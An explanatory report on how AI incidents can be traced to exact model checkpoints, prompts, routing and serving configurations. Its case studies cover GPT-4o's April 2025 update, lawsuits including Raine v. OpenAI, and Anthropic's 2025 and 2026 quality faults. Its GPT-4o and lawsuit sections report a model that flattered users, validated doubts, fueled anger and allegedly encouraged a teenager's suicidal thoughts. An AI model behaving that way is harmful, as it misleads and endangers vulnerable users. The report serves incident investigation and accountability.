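# Deployment records that link AI incidents to exact model versions and configurations

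## What has to be identified when an AI system causes harm

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that almost led to harm. To explain either, investigators need to know which system was running at the time, and the product name rarely identifies it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each combine models with other software, and their developers keep changing both. A deployment record is a dated history of those changes. It shows which versions ran, when, and for what share of traffic, and it includes keys that link them to incident reports. Such records are part of post-market surveillance, the systematic collection and analysis of safety information after a product goes on sale, a practice that is decades old for medicines but still new for AI.

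In an invented case, a man who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot, Harbor 3, whether he can add ibuprofen for his back, and it answers that the combination is safe. A week later he is in hospital with internal bleeding, and his daughter sends the company a screenshot with the date and the product name. A month later, an investigator types the same question into Harbor 3 and gets a correct warning. The investigator can't tell from the screenshot whether the company has since replaced the model, something earlier in the man's conversation steered the answer, a safety filter was down that afternoon, or he got an answer that the same system would give once in a thousand tries.

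Telling them apart takes information that mostly sits with the company. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator would need:

- the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with times
- the exact version of the model and of the system
- settings such as the temperature and the random seed, both explained below
- the tools involved, with their versions
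- a log of recent changes to any of this

Their subject is agents, AI systems that act through tools, but little on the list is peculiar to agents.

### The path of a request

A router, software that assigns each request to a model, may handle the man's question before any model does. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in March 2026 ChatGPT began switching paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the menu. OpenAI has also used its router to send conversations that show signs of acute distress to a different model from the one used for the rest of the chat. The conversations most likely to end in a report of harm are therefore also among those most likely to have changed models partway.

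Next, the scaffolding, which is the code that manages a model's context, tools and outputs, assembles the text that the model will process. It usually includes a system prompt by default, a set of instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's input. In January 2026 OpenAI used a system prompt update to give GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. After the system prompt, the scaffolding adds the earlier messages and, in many products, stored notes about the user from past conversations, known as a memory. If Harbor's memory held an old remark that the man took no regular medication, that remark may have been in the input. An investigator who types the same sentence into a fresh account is then sending a different request.

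Tools also add material to the model's input. A search engine returns whatever pages rank highest that day, and a database may time out. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that usually looks up a customer's order history but sometimes hits a lookup limit and gives generic advice instead. Harbor might usually consult a table of drug interactions but have failed to reach it on the day of the incident.

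Filters can act before or after the main model, and are often separate models that classify text as acceptable or not. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can decline a request to Claude, after which the developer may retry it on another Claude model. Anthropic's own apps retry automatically by default. When the classifiers block a request to a Claude Fable model, an Opus model answers it, Anthropic labels the response with the model that produced it, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger the switch. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar classifiers that reroute high-risk requests related to hacking from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

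One thing to identify is the model's checkpoint, a saved set of its weights (the learned numbers that determine its computations) from a particular point in training. How long the model reasons before answering and how the software picks each word are settings separate from the weights. According to OpenAI, the "Extended" thinking level of GPT-5.2 Thinking ran lower than intended from January 10 to February 4, 2026, because of a mistake the company made while adjusting other levels.

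The lowest layer is the serving stack: the hardware, compiler, numerical precision, sampling code and routing that run a model for users. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes for developers, reports in an entry for February 3, 2026 that GPT-5.2 became about 40% faster with its weights unchanged. An entry from March reports a fix to GPT-5.4's image encoder that may improve image understanding.

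Together, these parts make up the configuration, which is everything besides the user's input that shapes an output. The daughter's report names one product, but the investigator needs to know which configuration that product was using at a particular minute.

### One name, several systems

Companies offer models to developers under two kinds of name. A snapshot is a checkpoint offered under a dated or numbered name that the provider says will not change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different checkpoint. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, is itself a snapshot. Google sells "stable" Gemini models that "usually don't change" alongside "latest" names that it re-points with each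 release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's chat-latest tracks the model in ChatGPT, and the company's changelog has entries for it on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. All four entries call chat-latest a "snapshot", but none gives a dated name for the checkpoint behind it.

The date when an alias switched to a new snapshot can be as hard to find as the snapshot it points to. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its *Models overview* documentation that it moved aliases to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of release, so for several days an outsider could not tell which snapshot had answered. In the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when gpt-4o had begun to point to its August 2024 snapshot. A reply listed the current target of each alias but not the dates of the switches.

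Pinning a model name to a true snapshot does not rule out behavior drift, a change over time in the outputs obtained under that name. Anthropic promises constant weights for each model ID but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around them. It tells developers that if a previously stable ID starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

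Two people using the same product on the same day can also get different systems. In a staged rollout, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users and then enlarges the share, so both versions run under the product's name for days or weeks. In an A/B test, the provider splits users into groups, often at random, gives each group a different variant and compares the results. When OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 Sol to eligible paying users in July 2026, it warned that availability might vary during the rollout, and it attributes its adjustments of thinking time to "ongoing experiments". For some requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI applies additional checks that depend on recent account activity, and these can end with an offer to retry on a faster, less capable model. The model can also change within a conversation, because existing chats continued with newer models when OpenAI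 retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026.

So the man and his neighbor could have asked Harbor 3 the same question on the same day, one using last month's checkpoint and the other using its replacement. Their system prompts could also have differed, because the company was testing a shorter one. Both would have seen "Harbor 3" at the top of the screen. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is the best-known real case of a model's behavior changing while its name stayed the same.

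### Same configuration, different output

Suppose the company hands over everything: the checkpoint, the prompt, the memory, the tool results. The investigator may still get a different answer.

The usual reason is sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

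$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Raising it shifts probability from the top-scoring token to the others. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy example of a customer support agent with four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top-scoring step, looking up the order, has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks the second-highest step, escalating the case to a human, about one time in five. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw can change the rest of the run.

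This kind of randomness is repeatable in principle. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal write one round of an agent's work as

$$Y_r = D_{\lambda}(P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid S_r), R_r)$$

where $Y_r$ is the output, $\theta$ the weights, $S_r$ everything the agent has available at that moment (goal, conversation, memory, tools, surroundings), $D_\lambda$ the sampling procedure with its settings, and $R_r$ the state of the random number generator. With all of these fixed, the output is fixed. The formula doubles as a list of what to log. It carries a condition, though, which is that the numerical environment must be the same as well, and on a shared commercial service it usually isn't.

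Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token, does not guarantee identical outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes the belief that it does, usually when paired with a fixed seed, as a common assumption, and cites a large study in which outputs differed anyway. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab ran the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

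The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can alter its result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which its chips add numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens appears in a user's answer. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with them.

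Hardware adds to the variation. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities of possible next tokens fluctuated around an average. Besides batching, they point to the likelihood that successive requests run on different processors. OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the company offers a seed setting and a "system_fingerprint" field to help developers track such changes.

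If a configuration produces some output with probability $p$, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. In the Feynman test, the rarer wording appeared 8 times in 1,000. At that rate, an investigator would miss it in 100 reruns about 45% of the time, and would need about 373 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it. The single correct warning that Harbor gave the investigator is therefore almost worthless as evidence against the daughter's report.

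### What a link between incident and configuration is for

Incident databases are one of three kinds of public document that outsiders can start from. They collect reports about harm involving AI from news coverage, public submissions or both. The best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit reports, and the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Ezell and colleagues found that such databases lack activity logs and system details, and the submission forms limit what the databases can hold.

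A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits, usually published at launch. It is called a system card when it covers the whole product. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, includes results from tests for disallowed content. A changelog is a dated list of changes to a product, as detailed as the company chooses to make it. Matching a database entry to a line in a changelog requires an identifier that appears in both, and a product name is poorly suited to this.

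People link incidents to configurations for different purposes, which require different information. Reproducing a single event requires the most. An investigator needs the whole configuration, the full input and, for a serious case, access to the same checkpoint in the same runtime environment. Often the investigator can at best establish how frequently each configuration gives the dangerous answer, for example in 3 runs out of 1,000 for one configuration and in none for another.

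Counting events per version requires far less detail about each event, but it also requires knowing each configuration's exposure, the amount of use it received. Suppose Harbor's company has nine reports of bad drug advice from a checkpoint that handled 90 million conversations and three from its successor, which handled 3 million. The successor has fewer reports but ten times as many per conversation. How to count the events is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or many.

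Each failure also has to be counted against the model that answered. Testers had trouble with this for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that one evaluator published blended scores that included answers from the fallback model, and another published two sets, with and without those answers. In a third test, of long agent tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 took over midway. A separate log event recorded the switch but the response did not, so anyone counting failures from the responses alone would have attributed Opus's mistakes to Fable.

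Checking whether a fix worked depends mainly on dates. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. An outsider checking whether the withdrawal fixed the problem would need to know when each group of users received and lost the snapshot, and how many flags there were per thousand conversations before, during and after. Without the traffic figures, a drop in reports after a patch could just mean that users, or the router, had switched to another model.

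## One model name, several models: GPT-4o in April 2025

ChatGPT included a model called GPT-4o from May 2024 until February 2026, but OpenAI replaced the model behind that name several times. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the first year, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the update that went wrong. Each involved new post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a trained model responds, so each produced new weights.

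OpenAI's release notes have six dated entries for that year: August 12, September 3 and November 20, 2024, and January 29, March 27 and April 25, 2025. The count of five may leave out the last, which OpenAI withdrew within days. In the August entry, OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet describe exactly how the responses differed. The November entry covers only paying users, so paying and non-paying users may have had different models under the same name for a while.

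### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began rolling out the April update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching early usage and user feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was too sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, which is a quick fix because it needs no retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

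Within a week, then, a user who only ever saw "GPT-4o" could have met four configurations:

| Period | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Until the rollout reached the user, April 24 or 25 | Previous version, presumably that of March 27 | Before the patch |
| From then until late on Sunday, April 27 | April update | Before the patch |
| From then until the rollback reached the user, April 28 or 29 | April update | Patched, perhaps more than once |
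| After the rollback | Previous version | Unknown: OpenAI did not state whether the patch stayed |

The date of a conversation is enough to identify the weights on Saturday and for most of Sunday. Both versions were running on Thursday, Friday, Monday and Tuesday, and OpenAI has not published which users had which, so the date alone doesn't identify the weights on those days. Dates before Thursday also leave a small uncertainty, because OpenAI had already A/B tested the update on a small number of users and its account doesn't include the test's dates.

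Two users with the same weights and prompt also did not necessarily get the same behavior. OpenAI found that in some cases a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It is also unknown how many conversations each configuration handled. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week but did not break that figure down by model or by day.

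### What changed in training, and why the tests missed it

In post-training, OpenAI first trains a model on example answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses with several reward signals and training the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The result depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how heavily it weights each one.

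The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal scores them 4 and 9. The frank answer wins on the primary signal alone. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs signal 0.4, the frank answer scores 6.4 and the flattering one 6.6. Training now favors the flattering answer, even though the primary signal's scores have not changed.

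OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, and the company's account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. So although OpenAI knew exactly which update was at fault, it could only say which changes "may have played a part".

The update had passed several checks. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. That result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of their metrics, and the model was likely to do well on that metric after being trained on the same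 kind of data.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The company gave more weight to the quantitative results than to their impressions and launched the model. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B results look good.

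### What OpenAI told users

OpenAI's release note of April 25 described better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. It did not mention a new reward signal. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) quotes a post from the same day in which chief executive Sam Altman said the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". A user who noticed the next day that ChatGPT had become oddly flattering could have learned from these notices that the model had been updated, but little about what had changed.

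A week later OpenAI admitted that its release notes had contained too little information and that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates.

The company has kept these promises unevenly. On May 12, 2025, OpenAI disclosed even a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions about when to call the image generator. A June note on a voice update lists known limitations, including unintended sounds resembling advertisements. But the notes don't mention the o4-mini snapshot that OpenAI withdrew that same month until the entry announcing its withdrawal. The entries for the February and March 2026 updates to GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant describe improvements in tone and style but list no limitations.

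Even a fuller note would not have identified a checkpoint. The GPT-4o entry that comes closest, dated March 27, 2025, refers developers to "the newest snapshot of chatgpt-4o-latest", which is an alias. That day, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that the release notes were "limited to a single tweet" (Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*). The March version matters because it was the last one listed before the death that led to the best-known lawsuit over GPT-4o.

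### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him technical help. OpenAI began to roll out the April update 13 days after his death, so he could have used the updated version only if he was in the earlier A/B test. OpenAI's records of who was in the test would show whether he was.

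The Raines base their case on earlier decisions by OpenAI, not on the April update. In the opening of *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they blame features that they say OpenAI designed into GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024, including persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy. *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* adds two revisions of the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule of refusing to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The original complaint described OpenAI's model specifications as designed to prevent "the very harm" that killed their son, but the amended complaint omits that phrase.

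The evidence that the February revision had an effect is its timing. According to the parents, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. But OpenAI's release notes list GPT-4o updates on January 29 and March 27, both within or at the edge of that period. A revised Model Spec also affects users only once OpenAI trains a model on it or changes a prompt to match. The first listed GPT-4o update after the February 12 revision came on March 27, and by the family's figures Adam was already averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT in March. For the revision to explain that rise, OpenAI must have made a change that its notes omit, or trained an earlier version on the new rules before publishing them. Either is possible, but he may also have used ChatGPT more because his condition was getting worse.

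Two other pieces of evidence in the complaint depend on several versions sharing the name GPT-4o. To show that GPT-4o was sycophantic, the Raines quote OpenAI's admission that it "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April update, which came after Adam's death, so the quotation is weak evidence about the version he used. Earlier versions may also have been sycophantic, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

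The other is a pair of test results from the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* contrasts GPT-4o's perfect score on single prompts about self-harm instructions with its score of 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn score is more relevant to the case because Adam's conversations were long. But the complaint identifies the tested model only as "GPT-4o", so applying the scores to his conversations assumes that the tested version behaved like the one he used.

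The transcripts are much stronger evidence. If they are accurate, they show what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, whichever checkpoint wrote it. They cannot show whether the responses resulted from the launch design, a later update, the memory feature or the length of the conversations. The Raines state in their strict product liability claim that the defective "model or unit" reached Adam unchanged from how OpenAI had designed and distributed it. That wording suits a product that stays the same after it leaves the factory, but OpenAI's notes list three updates to GPT-4o between September 2024, when Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, and his death.

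OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death, and none of its defenses below depends on which version of the model answered him. In its court filing of November 25, 2025, it argued that a full reading of the chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited his statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and cited terms of use that forbid asking it for advice about self-harm, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI was faulting Adam for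 using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

### The wider litigation

Like the Raines' lawsuit, a San Francisco complaint from April 2026 blames GPT-4o. It alleges that the model fed the delusions of a 53-year-old entrepreneur, who came to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnea. Here too, the name alone doesn't show which of the successive versions was involved.

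When a report names only ChatGPT, even more models could have been involved. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 of that year, so whether GPT-4o could have been involved depends on when she asked.

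California's courts have brought many of the private suits together in one proceeding, as OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced in February. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more on October 14, which the group expects to join the same proceeding. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The attorneys general of eight states sued separately on the same day, and Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and the harms they cite include encouragement of suicide and of delusions. A claim about what a company told the public depends less on the exact checkpoint than a claim that a particular design caused a particular death.

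### Tying a conversation to a checkpoint

Users and their families can usually supply the text of a conversation and its date. The Raines found their son's chats by searching his devices after he died, and they can place one of his last messages at 4:33 in the morning on April 11. To get from that minute to a configuration, an investigator would need several records that only OpenAI could have kept:

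- which checkpoint answered each message, including any A/B test the account was in
- the system prompt in force at that minute
- what the account's memory contained at the time
- which version of the moderation software scored the messages

The last of these matters because the Raines rely on moderation scores. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but gave his final photograph a risk score of 0%. If those figures come from logs made at the time, they show what OpenAI could have known. If someone produced them later by running the same messages through OpenAI's moderation service, they reflect whichever version was running then.

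OpenAI has given the court the chat transcripts, at first entirely under seal, according to its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). A transcript may not include any of the four records. Outsiders can't rerun the conversations in ChatGPT because it no longer offers GPT-4o. OpenAI could rerun them if it has kept the version that ran in early April 2025. If the rollback restored that version, OpenAI still had it on April 28, 17 days after Adam's death.

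## Same weights, different behavior: Claude's faults of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's April 2025 update released new weights under an existing model name. Users noticed Anthropic's Claude getting worse in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. Anthropic published a postmortem after each episode, attributing the decline to three separate but overlapping causes rather than to new weights. The causes were in the serving stack in 2025 and, in 2026, in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer and sends requests to the model over the internet.

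### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own API (the interface that developers' software uses to send requests to a model) and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needs its own optimized code. Anthropic aims for equal quality across all these platforms and chips, but its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes several weeks when the company fell short.

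On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). These servers gave worse answers to short requests, though Anthropic did not explain why. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing (how requests are spread across servers) misrouted many more short requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

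About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, which can happen even when a fault affects little of the traffic. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous one. Some users therefore got a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

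The output corruption began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the API servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's first notice, in which the company blamed a rollout of the inference stack for problems with Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 on August 28. The dates and models match the output corruption.

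The compiler fault arose in sampling, the random draw of each next token. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens and draws only from the most likely ones, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. The model is too large for one chip, so ranking the tokens means comparing numbers held on different chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate "top-k" routine, which finds the most likely tokens but may make mistakes among the least likely.

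In December 2024 Anthropic had noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. In an invented example, two tokens have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400. One step calculates the maximum in 32 bits and gets 0.401. Another step selects tokens that reach that maximum, but it works in 16 bits, where both probabilities round to about 0.4004, so it selects neither.

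Anthropic added a workaround at the time. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate top-k routine, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had their debugging tools on.

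Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, and complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. The company could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, so it is unknown whether that model ever had it, but Anthropic rolled back the code there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k routine and warned that some users might need to readjust their top-p setting. The fix therefore also changed the configuration while the model names stayed the same.

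| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own platforms | Bedrock and Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix deployed September 4, rollout complete by September 16 | Bedrock: at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Vertex AI: under 0.0004% |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28 for Opus; August 25–September 2 for Sonnet | Not affected |
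| Approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26; rolled back September 4 for Haiku and September 12 for Opus | Not affected |

When a user complains about Sonnet 4, the platform they used is a better clue to the cause than the model name. During the worst hour, about one request in six went to the wrong servers. On Bedrock the share never exceeded one in 500, and on Vertex AI it stayed below one in 250,000.

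Anthropic's published dates for these faults are inconsistent. The postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 for the deployment that triggered the compiler fault. In its status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dated the routing error from August 5 to September 4 and called it resolved. According to the postmortem, Anthropic began deploying the fix on September 4 and didn't finish rolling it out to its own platforms and Vertex AI until September 16. The Bedrock rollout was still under way when the postmortem was published. An investigator relying on the status page would therefore treat a bad answer from September 10 as unrelated to the routing error, perhaps wrongly.

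### How a small share of traffic hides a large fault

Suppose that a fault makes bad answers ten times as likely on a share $f$ of traffic and leaves the rest alone. If the normal rate of bad answers is $b$, the overall rate becomes

$$(1-f)\,b + f \cdot 10b = (1+9f)\,b$$

At $f = 0.8\%$ the overall rate is 1.07 times normal, and at $f = 16\%$ it is 2.44 times normal. Engineers who compare the affected servers with the others see the full factor of ten in both cases. The factor of ten is hypothetical, because Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were.

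Sorting answers by server pool would greatly reduce the number that evaluators have to grade. Suppose 1% of answers are normally bad. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.07%, using the conventional 5% threshold for false alarms, evaluators would have to grade about 310,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it. At the 16% peak, they would need about 1,300 from each period. If they sorted the answers by server pool, about 100 from each pool would be enough at any time, because they would be comparing rates of 1% and 10%.

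For this shortcut, the comparison should cover only short requests, since long ones may go wrong for other reasons. The log also has to record which pool produced each answer, since the text of a bad answer won't show it.

### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the next wave of complaints to three changes in the scaffolding. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Developers who called the API with their own software were unaffected.

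One was a lower default for reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much Claude thinks before it answers. When Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February 2026, the default was high, and for some users the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In its own tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in the release note for version 2.1.68 (reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*), where it called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default.

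According to the postmortem, the company reversed the decision on April 7, but its release notes suggest that individual subscribers had the lower default for about two weeks longer. The Claude Code changelog entry for April 7, version 2.1.94, restores high effort for business plans and for people who use Claude Code with an API key or through a cloud platform. It doesn't mention Pro and Max, the plans for individual subscribers. Those plans appear in Anthropic's digest for April 20–24, which says that their default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 "is now high (was medium)".

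The April 7 entry also shows that the lower default effort level applied to customers who used Claude Code through Bedrock or Vertex AI. Cloud customers had largely escaped the faults of 2025, which were in Anthropic's servers, but the effort level is set by Claude Code itself and sent with each request.

On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change that contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so at each turn the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic caches recently processed text to make repeated requests cheaper, but removes it after a period of inactivity, so someone who returns to an old session has to pay to process the whole history again. The new code was meant to reduce that cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a session had been idle for more than an hour.

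Instead, it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and Claude lost the reasoning behind its current work as well. Claude kept going without it, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The altered history also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on April 10, in version 2.1.101.

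The last change, on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt. Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and the instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure each line's effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction, which Sonnet 4.6 had also received, on April 20 in version 2.1.116.

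People who switched to Opus 4.7 on its first day got the new weights and the new instruction together, so their experience doesn't distinguish the effects of one from the other. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 are a better comparison because that model's weights did not change on April 16.

A Max subscriber on Opus 4.6 who always installed the latest version and never changed the effort setting would still have gone through several configurations, which the table lists.

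| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Reasoning after an idle hour | Length limit in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Medium | Kept | No |
| March 26–April 9 | Medium | Deleted on every turn | No |
| April 10–15 | Medium | Bug fixed | No |
| April 16–19 | Medium | Bug fixed | Yes |
| From April 20 | High, from some day that week | Bug fixed | No |

A colleague on a Team plan would have had high effort from April 7. Another who updated late could have kept the deletion bug past April 10, because the fix came in a new version of the program. Anthropic's changelog mentions separate "stable" and "latest" release channels for one common way of installing Claude Code on a Mac, so even people who updated promptly could still have had different versions.

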